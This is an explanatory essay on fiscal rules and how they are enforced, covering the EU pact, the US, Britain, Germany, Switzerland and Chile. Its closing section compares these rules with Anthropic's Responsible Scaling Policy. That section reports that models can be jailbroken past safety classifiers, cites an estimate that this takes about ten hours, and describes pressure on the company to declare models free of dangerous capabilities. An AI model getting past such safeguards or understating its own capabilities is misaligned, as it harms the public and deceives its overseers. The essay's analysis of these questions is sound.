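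The pact's first serious test came in 2003, when the Council found that Germany and France, the euro area's two largest economies, had excessive deficits. Both deficits were heading for about 4 per cent of GDP that year. In the autumn the Commission offered each country an extra year, until 2005, to get below 3 per cent. In return, it wanted the Council to give them formal notice, the last step before sanctions, and to require them to cut their structural deficits in 2004, Germany by 0.8 per cent of GDP and France by 1 per cent.

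On 25 November 2003, the Commission's recommendations failed to win the necessary majority. The ministers instead adopted "conclusions" that held the procedure "in abeyance" and recorded promises by Germany and France to cut 0.6 and 0.8 per cent. These cuts differed little from those the Commission had recommended. The important change was that the promises were voluntary, whereas a formal notice would have exposed the two countries to a fine. Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain objected. Germany and France could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's.

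The Commission took the Council to the European Court of Justice, which annulled the Council's conclusions in July 2004. The Court held that the Council could not replace the legal procedure with one of its own, or change its earlier recommendations unless the Commission proposed it. But it also held that the Council had no duty to adopt what the Commission recommended, so a procedure could stall for lack of votes and nobody could make ministers act. The Commission soon accepted the 2005 deadline without seeking further steps.

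Governments then changed the rules in 2005. The reform gave each country its own medium-term budget objective, allowed longer deadlines, and let the Council repeat a step in the deficit procedure if the economy unexpectedly worsened. It also widened the list of "relevant factors" that could excuse a deficit. The list included the cost of European unification, which mattered to Germany. In 2006, after growth had picked up, France and Germany both had deficits below 3 per cent of GDP, and the Council closed their cases in 2007.

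### Making fines harder to block

In October 2009, a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would exceed 12 per cent of GDP, far more than its predecessor had admitted. The debt crisis that followed led to a package of laws in 2011, known as the six-pack, that strengthened the pact's limits and penalties. A euro member could now face a fine of 0.2 per cent of GDP as soon as the Council found that it had taken no effective action to correct an excessive deficit.

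The six-pack also reversed the vote on that fine. Once the Commission recommends it, the fine takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. Germany, France and Italy, which have about 60 per cent of the euro area's population, could block an ordinary decision against a small country, because the remaining countries would fall well short of the required 65 per cent of the population. To stop a fine under the reversed vote, the three would need at least eight other countries. In a separate treaty signed in 2012, euro members promised to support the Commission at the earlier stages of deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them objected.

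These changes gave the decisive choice to the Commission, which was not much stricter. France was in the procedure from 2009 to 2018, and the Council extended its deadline three times on the Commission's recommendation. Asked in 2016 why France had been treated so leniently, Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, replied, "because it is France".

The EU first had to decide whether to impose the new fine in summer 2016. Spain had reported a deficit of about 5 per cent of GDP for 2015 and Portugal one of more than 4 per cent, both well above their targets. On 12 July, the Council found that neither country had taken effective action to reduce its deficit. The standard fine would have been about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. Both governments asked for leniency, citing their reforms and difficult economic conditions. On 27 July the Commission recommended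 fines of zero, and ministers let the recommendation stand. According to press reports, even Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's usually strict finance minister, had telephoned commissioners to argue against punishing Spain.

Yet the EU has fined governments for misreporting their statistics. In 2015 it fined Spain €18.9 million because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending, and in 2018 it fined Austria €26.8 million over false debt figures from the province of Salzburg. Spain's fine was less than a hundredth of the one it escaped the following year.

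Misreporting is easier to punish than running a deficit. Checking whether an official reported a bill requires no forecast, because it is a fact about the past. The culprits in the misreporting cases were regional, the sums were small, and few ministers expected to need leniency for the same offence. A deficit, by contrast, may come from a recession that the government did not cause, and a fine makes the deficit bigger.

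### Escape clauses, before and after the event

The six-pack also introduced a general escape clause. The clause lets countries depart temporarily from their required budget path in a severe downturn affecting the euro area or the whole EU, as long as this does not endanger their finances in the medium term. On 20 March 2020, as governments closed shops and factories to slow the pandemic, the Commission proposed using the clause, and finance ministers agreed three days later.

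In 2020 ministers used a clause that governments had written nine years earlier, without knowing who would need it, whereas in 2003 they had improvised relief for two countries that had already broken the limits. The clause covered every member, the Commission supported its use, and nobody could seriously dispute the emergency, since the EU's output fell by about 6 per cent that year. For these reasons, using the clause damaged the Pact's credibility less than the 2003 suspension had, although it permitted far more borrowing.

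Ending the relief was harder because the clause had neither an expiry date nor a numerical test for switching it off. EU output had returned to its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021, but the Commission kept the clause active through 2022 and then extended it for another year, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. By then, an outsider could no longer easily check whether the test for keeping the clause active was met.

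While the clause was active, governments negotiated new rules, which took effect in April 2024. Each country now agrees a path for its net expenditure over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. For countries above the limits, the Commission starts by forecasting what would plausibly bring debt down. Germany and other cautious governments also insisted on minimum yearly debt reductions. The 3 and 60 per cent limits remained because they are part of the treaties. In July 2024, a few months after the general clause ended, the Council opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy.

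The 2024 rules also contain a national escape clause for exceptional circumstances outside a government's control that have a major effect on its budget. In March 2025, after the United States cast doubt on its commitment to defend Europe, the Commission invited all members to use this clause for defence. By that November it was active for 16 countries, according to the European Commission's *Commission outlines priorities to boost EU competitiveness*. In June 2026 the Commission allowed some extra flexibility for investment that reduces dependence on fossil fuels, as Agence Europe's *European Commission grants limited fiscal flexibility to EU countries* reports.

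| | Suspension of 2003 | General clause, 2020 | Defence clauses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | None that the Court accepted | A provision from 2011 | A provision from 2024 |
| Reason | Weak growth and missed targets | Severe downturn | Need for more defence spending |
| Countries covered | Germany and France | All members | Those that ask |
| Limit on extra borrowing | Promised structural cuts | No figure | 1.5% of GDP a year |
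| End | Deficits below 3% in 2005 | No date at the start; ended after 2023 | 2028 |

The defence clauses have the size limit and end date that the general clause lacked, but they are weaker in that they allow for larger armies, which governments expect to keep paying for, whereas a pandemic recession is temporary. In 2028, governments will therefore have to cut other spending, raise taxes or ask for an extension.

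Belgium's net expenditure is forecast to grow by 3.1 per cent in 2027, above its ceiling of 2.5 per cent, but the clause's defence allowance covers the difference. The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026) reports that Belgium therefore still counts as compliant, although the Commission expects its deficit to reach 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2028 without new measures, the joint highest in the euro area with France.

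### The first proposed fine

By late 2026, ten countries were in the deficit procedure. On 24 November the Commission left eight of these cases in abeyance, including those of France, Italy, Poland and Belgium, according to EUbusiness' *States urged to act on EU policy priorities and control public finances* (2026). Unlike in 2003, "abeyance" here means that the Commission takes no further step for now, while the country remains bound by the Council's recommendation.

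The Commission asked the Council to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had taken no effective action. Valdis Dombrovskis, the commissioner for the economy, called them "particularly serious cases of non-compliance", according to The Sofia Globe's *Dombrovskis* (2026). Hungary can't be fined for its deficit because it is outside the euro, but it could lose EU funds. Bulgaria adopted the euro in January 2026 and could become the first country to pay such a fine.

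The defence clause at first protected Bulgaria by excusing the part of its 2025 deficit above 3 per cent of GDP. The deficit that year was 3.5 per cent, as The Sofia Globe's *EC recommends opening excessive deficit procedure against Bulgaria* (2026) explains. The deficit forecast for 2026 was too high for the clause to excuse, and in July the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure. Bulgaria's net expenditure was then on course to grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026, against a ceiling of 4.2 per cent. EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* puts the spending above the ceiling at 2.3 per cent of GDP after the allowance for defence.

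The maximum fine is now 0.02 per cent of GDP, or about €23 million for Bulgaria, and the EU can impose it again every six months. With a projected deficit of 5 per cent of GDP, Bulgaria would have had to deposit roughly €460 million under the 1997 formula. EU finance ministers next meet on 11 December and should then vote on whether Bulgaria took effective action, though they may decide on the fine later.

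Bulgaria's prime minister, Roumen Radev, considers the fine unfair because his government took office only in May and plans to cut the deficit sharply next year. He calls the fine financially "symbolic" but damaging to the country's reputation. He believes earlier governments escaped fines because the old ones were so large that nobody would impose them (The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026)).

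The Commission's treatment of Germany partly supports Radev's complaint. In the same week, the Commission found that Germany was not meeting the deficit criterion, but it put off a procedure because the forecasts for 2026 were uncertain, according to il Giornale's *Vergogna Ue. La Germania sfora, ma per Berlino nessuna procedura di infrazione* (2026). Still, Bulgaria's spending exceeded its ceiling by an unusually wide margin. Bulgaria's case would be better evidence of equal treatment if a large country had ever overspent by as much and faced the same proposal.

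### Why nobody has paid

Finance ministers may go easy on each other because they expect to need leniency themselves. Suppose that fining another country is worth 1 unit to a minister, because it discourages borrowing that could cost the minister's own taxpayers, while a fine on the minister's own country would be a loss of 10 units. If voting for leniency today lowers the chance of that fine by more than 10 percentage points, the minister will vote for leniency. Few governments think they are at risk in a boom, but many are near the limit together in a recession, so support for enforcement is weakest when the limit would actually constrain borrowing.

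The 2003 vote mostly fits this pattern. Portugal, which was in the excessive deficit procedure, and Italy, which was close to the limit, sided with Germany and France, while Finland and Spain, which had sound budgets, opposed them. The Netherlands fits less well, since it took the strict side in a year when its own deficit turned out to be above 3 per cent. In *The Stability and Growth Pact* (2011), Ludger Schuknecht and three colleagues at the European Central Bank argued that governments had weakened the rules and failed to enforce them, and called for penalties that left less to political judgement.

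The reversed vote of 2011 was designed to solve this problem, but Spain and Portugal still paid nothing. In 2016 the ministers did not have to block a fine, because the Commission never recommended one. The penalty is itself time-inconsistent. Threatening a large fine is useful beforehand, but once a government has overspent, collecting the money worsens its deficit and gives its voters a grievance against the EU. Because everyone can foresee this, the threat deters less than the size of the fine suggests. A smaller fine is more believable, and the damage to a government's reputation may matter more than the money. The Bulgarian case will be the first evidence on whether ministers are willing to impose a smaller fine.

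### Rules or standards

Another reading is that governments were right to set bad limits aside. Romano Prodi, who led the Commission in 2002, called the Pact "stupid", like all rigid decisions. In 2003 Germany's economy was stagnating, and its debt was only slightly above 60 per cent of GDP. Larger budget cuts might have prolonged the slump while doing little to make that debt safer.

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, Álvaro Leandro and Jeromin Zettelmeyer developed this criticism in *Redesigning EU Fiscal Rules* (2021). They argue that no simple number can separate safe debt from dangerous debt, because the answer depends on interest rates and growth:

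change in debt ratio ≈ (interest rate − growth rate) × debt ratio − primary balance

A country with debt of 100 per cent of GDP and growth of 3 per cent needs a primary surplus of about 1 per cent of GDP to keep its debt ratio steady if it pays 4 per cent interest, but it can run a primary deficit of 2 per cent if it pays only 1 per cent. Adding an exception for each such circumstance makes the rules complicated and still leaves some cases uncovered, which is roughly what happened to the Pact.

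They therefore propose replacing the numerical rules with standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive safely is a standard, because someone has to judge in each case whether a driver has met it. The treaty already contains a standard, since it requires members to "avoid excessive government deficits". Analysts would simulate many possible paths for growth, interest rates and budgets, and a government would have to act unless its debt was very likely to be sustainable. If the government and the Commission disagreed, an independent body, preferably the European Court of Justice, would decide instead of the Council.

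In 2003, the ministers mixed up the question of whether Germany's deficit was acceptable with the question of whether they might need the same leniency themselves. A judge might well have accepted the deficit, but Germany would have had to persuade someone who did not expect to need that leniency.

A standard works only if the forecast behind it is sound. An analysis based on the official figures of 2007 would probably have judged Ireland and Spain safe just before their property booms collapsed. Forecasters can also disagree widely about growth ten years ahead, which gives a government plenty to dispute in court. It also makes problems harder for voters to spot than under a numerical limit, where anyone can see that a deficit of 3.5% of GDP exceeds 3%. The 2024 reform partly follows the proposal by basing each country's spending path on an analysis of its debt, but it keeps numerical limits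 and leaves the decisions with the Council.

### Whether budgets moved anyway

A third view is that the Pact restrained borrowing without ever collecting a fine. Deficits cluster near 3 per cent more than they otherwise would, which gives this view some support, as do individual cases. Portugal reduced its deficit to about 2 per cent of GDP in 2016, the year it escaped a fine, and Spain was below 3 per cent by 2018. In October 2018 the Commission rejected Italy's draft budget, the first time it had done so to any country, because the planned deficit of 2.4 per cent broke earlier commitments on the structural balance. By December the Italian government had agreed to 2.04 per cent.

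Other factors were at work in all three countries. Portugal and Spain were recovering from deep recessions, and recovery shrinks deficits even without pressure from the Commission. Italy's government was paying over 3 percentage points more than Germany's to borrow for ten years, and the gap narrowed when Italy gave way. The dispute with the Commission may have alarmed lenders, in which case the Pact worked through the bond market rather than its own penalties.

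Governments still make an effort to get their deficits below the limit. When revised figures in September 2026 confirmed that Italy's deficit for 2025 had been 3.1 per cent of GDP, Italy had to stay in the excessive deficit procedure for another year. Euractiv's *Italien bleibt in der Haushaltszwangsjacke der EU gefangen* describes this as a setback for Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, who faces an election in 2027 and has presented herself as careful with public money. The Commission may close the case next spring if the final figures for 2026 are good enough, though its forecast that Italy will stay within the limit afterwards depends on the allowances for defence and energy.

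## National debt and deficit limits that held or gave way

National limits on debt and deficits are easier to undo than the EU's because the politicians they bind can often repeal them.

| Limit | Who wrote it | What it measures | Who judges a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US deficit targets, 1985 | Congress, by ordinary law | Forecast deficit in dollars | The head of Congress's audit office, then the president's budget office | Automatic spending cuts |
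| US debt ceiling | Congress, by ordinary law | Total federal debt in dollars | The Treasury, which must stop borrowing | Possible default |
| British fiscal rules since 1997 | The finance minister of the day | Borrowing and debt, mostly as forecasts | The Treasury, then an independent forecaster from 2010 | Embarrassment |
| German debt brake, 2009 | Two-thirds of both chambers | Structural deficit as a share of GDP | The Federal Constitutional Court | Judges can void the budget |
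| Swiss debt brake, 2003 | Parliament and voters | Spending compared with revenue | The finance ministry and parliament | Lower spending in later years |
| Chilean structural rule, 2001 | Each president sets a target | Structural balance, also corrected for the copper price | The government, using independent panels' estimates | Embarrassment |

### America's deficit targets

In 1985 the US federal deficit was $212 billion, or 5.1 per cent of GDP, and the parties could not agree on how to reduce it. Congress also had to pass a bill raising the legal ceiling on federal debt. Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings used that bill to pass a timetable for balancing the budget by 1991.

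The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains that the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act set yearly deficit targets without saying which taxes to raise or which programmes to cut. If the forecast deficit was too far above the year's target, the president had to order automatic cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. State pensions, health care for the poor and several other programmes were exempt, so the rest would have to shrink by more. Gramm told the Senate in 2011 that nobody had wanted the cuts to happen and that their purpose was to frighten both parties into a compromise.

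| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 ($ billion) | Target set in 1987 ($ billion) | Actual deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

In July 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the enforcement mechanism of the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act because it let an official of Congress dictate spending cuts that the president had to carry out. Congress repaired the mechanism in 1987 by giving the decision to the president's budget office. The same law postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993 and raised the 1988 deficit target to the figure originally set for 1987.

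The test was also flawed because it applied to a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year. If the actual deficit turned out larger, nothing happened. Officials could meet a target by using an optimistic forecast, selling assets, or delaying payments until after the date of the test.

By October 1990 the forecast deficit for the coming year was $147 billion, against a target of $64 billion. The law required cuts of about 35 per cent in defence and 32 per cent in other programmes that were not exempt, while the country was entering a recession and sending troops to the Persian Gulf. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years and replaced the fixed targets. The threat of cuts had produced a compromise, as Gramm had hoped, but only once the cuts had become too large for anyone to carry out.

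The replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act of 1990, capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required Congress to offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefits. Because these limits covered only Congress's decisions, a recession could increase the deficit without breaching them. They also protected savings that Congress had already voted for, whereas the 1985 act had required savings that nobody had yet agreed to.

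Congress renewed these limits twice, and the budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, partly because tax receipts boomed. The surpluses then weakened support for restraint. Congress exempted money for the 2000 census from the caps by calling it emergency spending, although the Constitution requires a census every ten years. In December 2002 Congress cancelled the automatic cuts that its recent tax and benefit laws would have triggered.

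### The debt ceiling

Congress has capped total federal debt since 1939 and has raised or suspended the cap whenever the debt came close to it. The cap applies to borrowing that results from taxes and spending Congress has already approved. When the debt reaches the cap, the Treasury can use accounting measures to keep paying its bills for some months, but would then have to stop paying some of them.

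A default would do the public far more harm than the extra debt, so the threat to enforce the debt ceiling is not believable, but it is still useful in bargaining. In 2011, Republicans in the House of Representatives refused to raise the ceiling until President Barack Obama accepted ten years of spending caps. The deal became law on the day the Treasury expected to run short of money, and the rating agency Standard & Poor's downgraded US debt three days later. A similar dispute in 2023 produced two years of caps.

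The US debt ceiling did not limit borrowing in July 2025, when one party controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress raised it by $5 trillion in a law that also cut taxes and, by official estimates, would add more than $3 trillion to deficits over ten years.

### Britain's changing rules

British finance ministers write their own fiscal rules, and a new minister can replace them within months. In 1997 Gordon Brown promised that, on average over an economic cycle, he would borrow only for investment, and that he would keep debt below 40 per cent of GDP. The Treasury decided when a cycle began, and in 2005, when the first promise looked hard to keep, it moved the start back two years, which brought earlier surpluses into the average. The government abandoned both rules in the financial crisis of 2008.

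In 2010 the British chancellor, George Osborne, created the Office for Budget Responsibility to make the official forecasts and judge whether the government was on course to meet its targets. Ministers no longer made that judgment, but they could still change the rules. Osborne missed his target of having debt fall as a share of GDP by 2015–16. In 2015 he promised a budget surplus by 2019–20, but he gave that up after the 2016 vote to leave the EU. Later chancellors wrote new rules in several years, including 2016, 2022 and 2024.

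Many of these rules apply to a forecast several years ahead, and the target year moves forward as time passes. A minister who must show debt falling in five years' time can borrow more now, promise unspecified spending cuts for year five, and do the same again a year later.

The rules have still affected policy. In November 2025 Rachel Reeves announced tax rises worth about £26 billion a year by 2029–30, partly to meet limits she had set herself. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without an independent forecast, and its borrowing costs rose so sharply that the Bank of England had to buy government bonds. Truss resigned within weeks. The missing forecast may have alarmed investors, but tax cuts of that size might have alarmed them anyway.

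### Germany's debt brake

Germany put its deficit limit, known as the debt brake, in the constitution in 2009. From 2016 it capped the federal government's structural deficit at 0.35 per cent of GDP. Changing the debt brake requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers of parliament, as FiscalFuture's *Germany at a crossroads* notes. In an emergency, a majority of the lower house, the Bundestag, can suspend the limit, but it must also adopt a plan for repaying the extra debt.

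The limit is much stricter than the EU's. If nominal GDP grows by 3 per cent a year, an annual deficit of 0.35 per cent of GDP eventually leads to federal debt of only about 12 per cent of GDP.

Germany's debt brake was easy to obey at first. The federal government took on no net new debt from 2014 to 2019, when employment was high and interest rates were falling. It used the brake's emergency clause from 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis.

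At the end of 2021, the German government still had permission to borrow €60 billion for the pandemic, and it transferred this permission to a climate fund for use in later years. Opposition members of the Bundestag sued, and on 15 November 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court voided the transfer. It held that the government had not adequately explained how the borrowing related to the pandemic, and that it could not save emergency borrowing from one year for use in another. The government declared an emergency for 2023 retroactively and had to cut its plans for 2024. A dispute over the 2025 budget later broke up the governing coalition.

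Germany's debt brake had the strongest enforcement of any limit in the table, but it was loosened only sixteen months after the ruling. Friedrich Merz's Christian Democrats, who had brought the lawsuit, campaigned on keeping the brake and won the election of February 2025. In March, Merz had the outgoing parliament amend it, because opponents would have had enough seats in the new one to block the change. *Will the German debt brake be further loosened?* (Solveen 2025) reports that the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats passed the amendment with the Greens' support. It exempts all defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP and creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection.

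New information explains the defence exemption better than it explains the infrastructure fund. Few people in 2009 expected a large war in Europe or doubts about American protection, and many supporters of the debt brake might have accepted an exception for them. But Germany's bridges and railways had been wearing out for years. In *Lektionen für die Reform der Schuldenbremse*, Schnitzer (2026) argued that the old limit was stricter than necessary. She chairs the government's council of economic advisers but was giving her own view. If she is right, the fund partly made up for a borrowing limit that had been set too low.

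Germany's debt brake still exists, but most borrowing now falls outside it. On 27 November 2026 the Bundestag approved a 2027 budget with €210 billion of borrowing, according to Euronews' *German Bundestag approves record 2027 budget as borrowing hits €210bn* (2026). The Bundesbank's *Public finances Monthly Report* (2026), which analysed the government's draft in August, put structural borrowing under the brake at €15.6 billion, exactly the permitted amount, and borrowing under the newer exemptions and special funds at about €170 billion.

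Some of that money replaces ordinary spending. The Bundesbank calculates that the federal government plans to borrow €46 billion for its infrastructure in 2027, but to invest only €17 billion more in it than in 2024. The fund is supposed to pay only for additional investment, a condition the government considers met if planned investment makes up at least 10 per cent of the core budget. In 2025 the actual share was 8.7 per cent. As with the American targets of 1985, a government can meet the requirement with a plan that it does not carry out.

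The government has also twice postponed the start of repayments on its emergency debt, first from 2023 to 2028 and then to 2033. The latest delay frees just over €9 billion a year from 2028.

Under Germany's amended debt brake, debt could rise from 63.5 per cent of GDP in 2025 to almost 90 per cent by 2040 and eventually beyond 100 per cent, according to the Bundesbank's *Outlook for public finances based on the three-stage approach*. The bank wants to phase out the defence exemption from 2030. *Für eine Schuldenbremse mit Biss* (Feld 2026) also argues for a strict brake. But the government's reform commission, set up in 2025, could not agree, and ntv's *Kommission zur Reform der Schuldenbremse kann sich offenbar nicht einigen* (2026) reported in July that the finance minister would receive three separate proposals. Any change needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers, a requirement that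 once made the brake hard to loosen and now makes the exemptions hard to remove.

### Switzerland's debt brake

In a referendum in 2001, after a decade of large deficits, 85 per cent of Swiss voters approved a debt brake, as Salvi (2024), in *The Debt Brake*, recounts. Since 2003 it has set an annual ceiling on federal spending:

spending ceiling = revenue × (trend output ÷ actual output)

Suppose the government expects revenue of 80 billion francs and output is 2 per cent below trend. The ratio of trend output to actual output is about 1.02, so the government may spend 81.6 billion and run a deficit of 1.6 billion. If output is 2 per cent above trend, it may spend only about 78.4 billion and has to run a surplus. Over a full cycle, the deficits and surpluses should roughly cancel out.

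After the year ends, officials recalculate the ceiling using actual revenue and record the difference between that ceiling and actual spending in a compensation account. If the government spent 81 billion when the corrected ceiling was 80 billion, the account shows a shortfall of 1 billion, which the government has to make up by keeping later spending below the ceiling. If the shortfall exceeds 6 per cent of annual spending, the government has to eliminate it within three years. An optimistic forecast therefore only postpones the cuts, whereas under the American targets it could prevent them altogether.

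In exceptional circumstances, a majority of all members in both chambers of the Swiss parliament can raise the federal spending ceiling. Since 2010, the government has normally had to offset this extra spending too, within six years. After the pandemic, parliament extended the deadline to 2035, much as Germany postponed its repayments. But federal debt had already fallen from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to less than 100 billion in 2019.

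Salvi, Schaltegger and Schmid (2020), in *Fiscal Rules Cause Lower Debt*, estimated how much of the improvement came from the brake. They used the synthetic control method to compare Switzerland with a weighted average of other countries that matched its record before 2003. They found that the brake lowered the debt ratio by 2.5 percentage points on average until 2010, and saw no sign that the federal government did this by cutting investment or shifting debt to the cantons, the Swiss states.

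*Does the Swiss Debt Brake Induce Sound Federal Finances?* (Pfeil and Feld, 2016) used the same method and found that the budget balance was about 3.6 percentage points better over five years. Both studies credit the brake with everything that changed in Switzerland after 2003 relative to the other countries, including any change in voters' attitude to debt. The first estimate also includes the financial crisis, which would make the brake look better if the crisis damaged public finances more in the comparison countries than in Switzerland.

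Paetz argues in *The Swiss debt brake after one decade* that Switzerland's budgets improved mainly because of favourable outside conditions. His simulations suggest that without the economic recovery of 2004, the brake would have seriously limited the government's ability to respond to a weak economy.

### Chile's independent panels

Chile's government depends heavily on revenue from copper, whose price can triple within a few years. Its fiscal rule, which began in 2001, applies to the structural balance, with a further correction for the difference between the current copper price and its long-run level. Two panels of outside experts make the estimates used in these corrections, so a finance minister cannot pass off a boom as permanent.

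In 2006 the panel put the long-run price of copper at 99 cents a pound, while the market price averaged more than $3. The government treated the extra revenue as temporary and saved much of it, despite protests from people who wanted it spent. By 2007 it had a surplus of about 8 per cent of GDP, and it used its savings to support the economy in the 2009 recession.

However, the panels do not choose the target. The government first aimed for a structural surplus of 1 per cent of GDP, then lowered the target to 0.5 per cent and later to zero, but still missed it in 2009. Later presidents set targets that allowed deficits. In 2024 the structural deficit was above 3 per cent of GDP, against a target of 1.9 per cent. Public debt rose from about 4 per cent of GDP in 2007 to more than 40 per cent.

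Independent experts can also be wrong. By 2013, after years of high prices, the panel's estimate of the long-run copper price had risen to about $3. In 2016 the market price averaged about $2.20.

### Why some limits lasted

The Swiss debt brake has the best record, and most of the usual explanations for why limits hold apply to it. It has strong popular support, adjusts to recessions, and took effect at a favourable time. With only six limits to compare, it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

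The other cases suggest that neither simplicity nor flexibility is enough to make a limit hold. The US debt ceiling is the simplest of the six limits, a single dollar figure that anyone can check, but it has restrained debt the least. British rules usually allowed for recessions and rarely lasted long. The Swiss brake combines flexibility with a compensation account, which requires governments to make up later for much of what they overspend now.

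Court enforcement does not explain why some limits held and others gave way. The Swiss parliament has kept to the debt brake even though Swiss courts cannot strike down the federal budget. In the United States, judges removed the enforcement mechanism. German judges enforced the limit so strictly that they may have hastened its amendment, although rising defence needs might have led to that anyway.

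Popular support fits the Swiss record better. Salvi and colleagues think the referendum helped the debt brake survive, because politicians who weaken it would be overruling the voters. In June 2024 the upper house of the Swiss parliament rejected a plan to put 15 billion francs for the army and Ukraine outside the brake. Germany faced a similar choice nine months later and allowed an exemption. But Switzerland is neutral and surrounded by friendly countries, so delaying the spending was less risky.

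The cantons are a better comparison, because many have their own debt brakes and they share a national economy and much of their political culture. Burret and Feld (2016) found that these brakes tend to reduce the deficits that follow elections and economic shocks, without much evasion. But each canton chose its own rules, so thrifty voters may explain part of the result there too.

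## What AI developers promised and what they did

AI developers write their own safety policies, judge for themselves whether they have complied, and can rewrite the policies when they like. In that respect, their promises resemble Britain's fiscal rules more than Switzerland's debt brake. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most informative case because it is the oldest and originally went furthest in stating when the company would stop.

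### What Anthropic undertook in 2023

Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The company's models were then at ASL-2. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon, would need ASL-3 safeguards against theft and misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models required safeguards it did not yet have ready.

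From the start the company left itself a way out, which it later widened:

| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | When Anthropic may go ahead anyway |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, after consulting governments |
| October 2024 | Anthropic restricts the model and pauses training of stronger ones | If another developer crosses a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
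| February 2026 | Anthropic publishes its assessment of the risk, with no commitment to pause | When it judges this right, with an explanation in a public report |

Anthropic justified the 2024 exception on the grounds that if a rival had already exposed the world to some danger, Anthropic's own model would add little to it. The company might then lower its safeguards, but it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and try to persuade the US government to regulate. Anthropic never used the exception, but it left the company a good deal of discretion, because Anthropic itself would have decided whether a rival was dangerous enough.

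### The first test

The policy first required something expensive in May 2025, when Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4. Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not shown that the risk was high either, and it still had no compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial.

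Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to "jailbreak", or trick into giving help they should refuse. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate AI filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Engineers had to build them into every product and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions the filters had blocked, and with partner companies that sell access to the same models. Karnofsky thinks these people, most of whom had other priorities, would not have finished the job without a public goal that everyone knew the leadership supported. He is less sure that the goal deserved so much effort.

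Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, where AI safety researchers debate, doubts that the effort achieved much. In a comment on Karnofsky's essay, he estimated that someone could still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, which would hardly hinder anyone seriously building a weapon. He added that he had thought about the question for only about five hours.

Anthropic did a great deal of work to meet the ASL-3 standard's requirement on misuse, but it met the requirement on theft partly by narrowing it. Some employees believed the standard required protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, even against skilled colleagues with authorised access to them, while others thought it required less. About a week before activating the safeguards, Anthropic revised the policy so that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky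 thinks the company would probably have met this lower standard even without its most prominent new measure, a limit on how fast data can leave its servers.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

The next level would have been far harder to reach. People at Anthropic generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from thieves backed by foreign governments, and the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would be capable enough to require this. The research organisation RAND had concluded that the strongest protection of this kind was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Karnofsky thought the company could comply in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be much the same.

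In February 2026, before that requirement took effect, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The conditions for pausing became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic itself committed to publishing roadmaps for its safety goals and risk reports on all its models, including those it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model, it has to explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. The new policy requires outside review of the risk reports only at a very high level of capability.

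Karnofsky's first argument for the change is that the old pledge distorted the company's judgement of risk. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to find that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company actually made unreasonable calls. His admission is valuable because outsiders could hardly have learned of the pressure otherwise, though it also helped his case for removing the pledge. A government near its deficit limit has the same incentive to make its accounts look better than they are.

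Karnofsky also argues that rivals would not have followed, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the common description of competition between AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gladly slow down if it could be sure the others would too. A company that stopped alone would also lose influence, since a proposal for everyone to slow down is more persuasive when it comes from whoever is winning. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, similarly told *Time* magazine that it made no sense to bind the company alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

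The goals had also become outdated. In 2023 governments seemed increasingly willing to regulate AI, and Karnofsky had hoped the policies would feed into laws. He and others had also chosen the required safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, without asking whether a company could build them in time. And they had imagined a recognisable line beyond which AI would be dangerous enough to alarm the public. The ASL-3 decision suggests that there is instead a wide grey zone, in which a developer can neither show that its model is safe nor convince others that it is dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that pausing in that zone would look like raising a false alarm.

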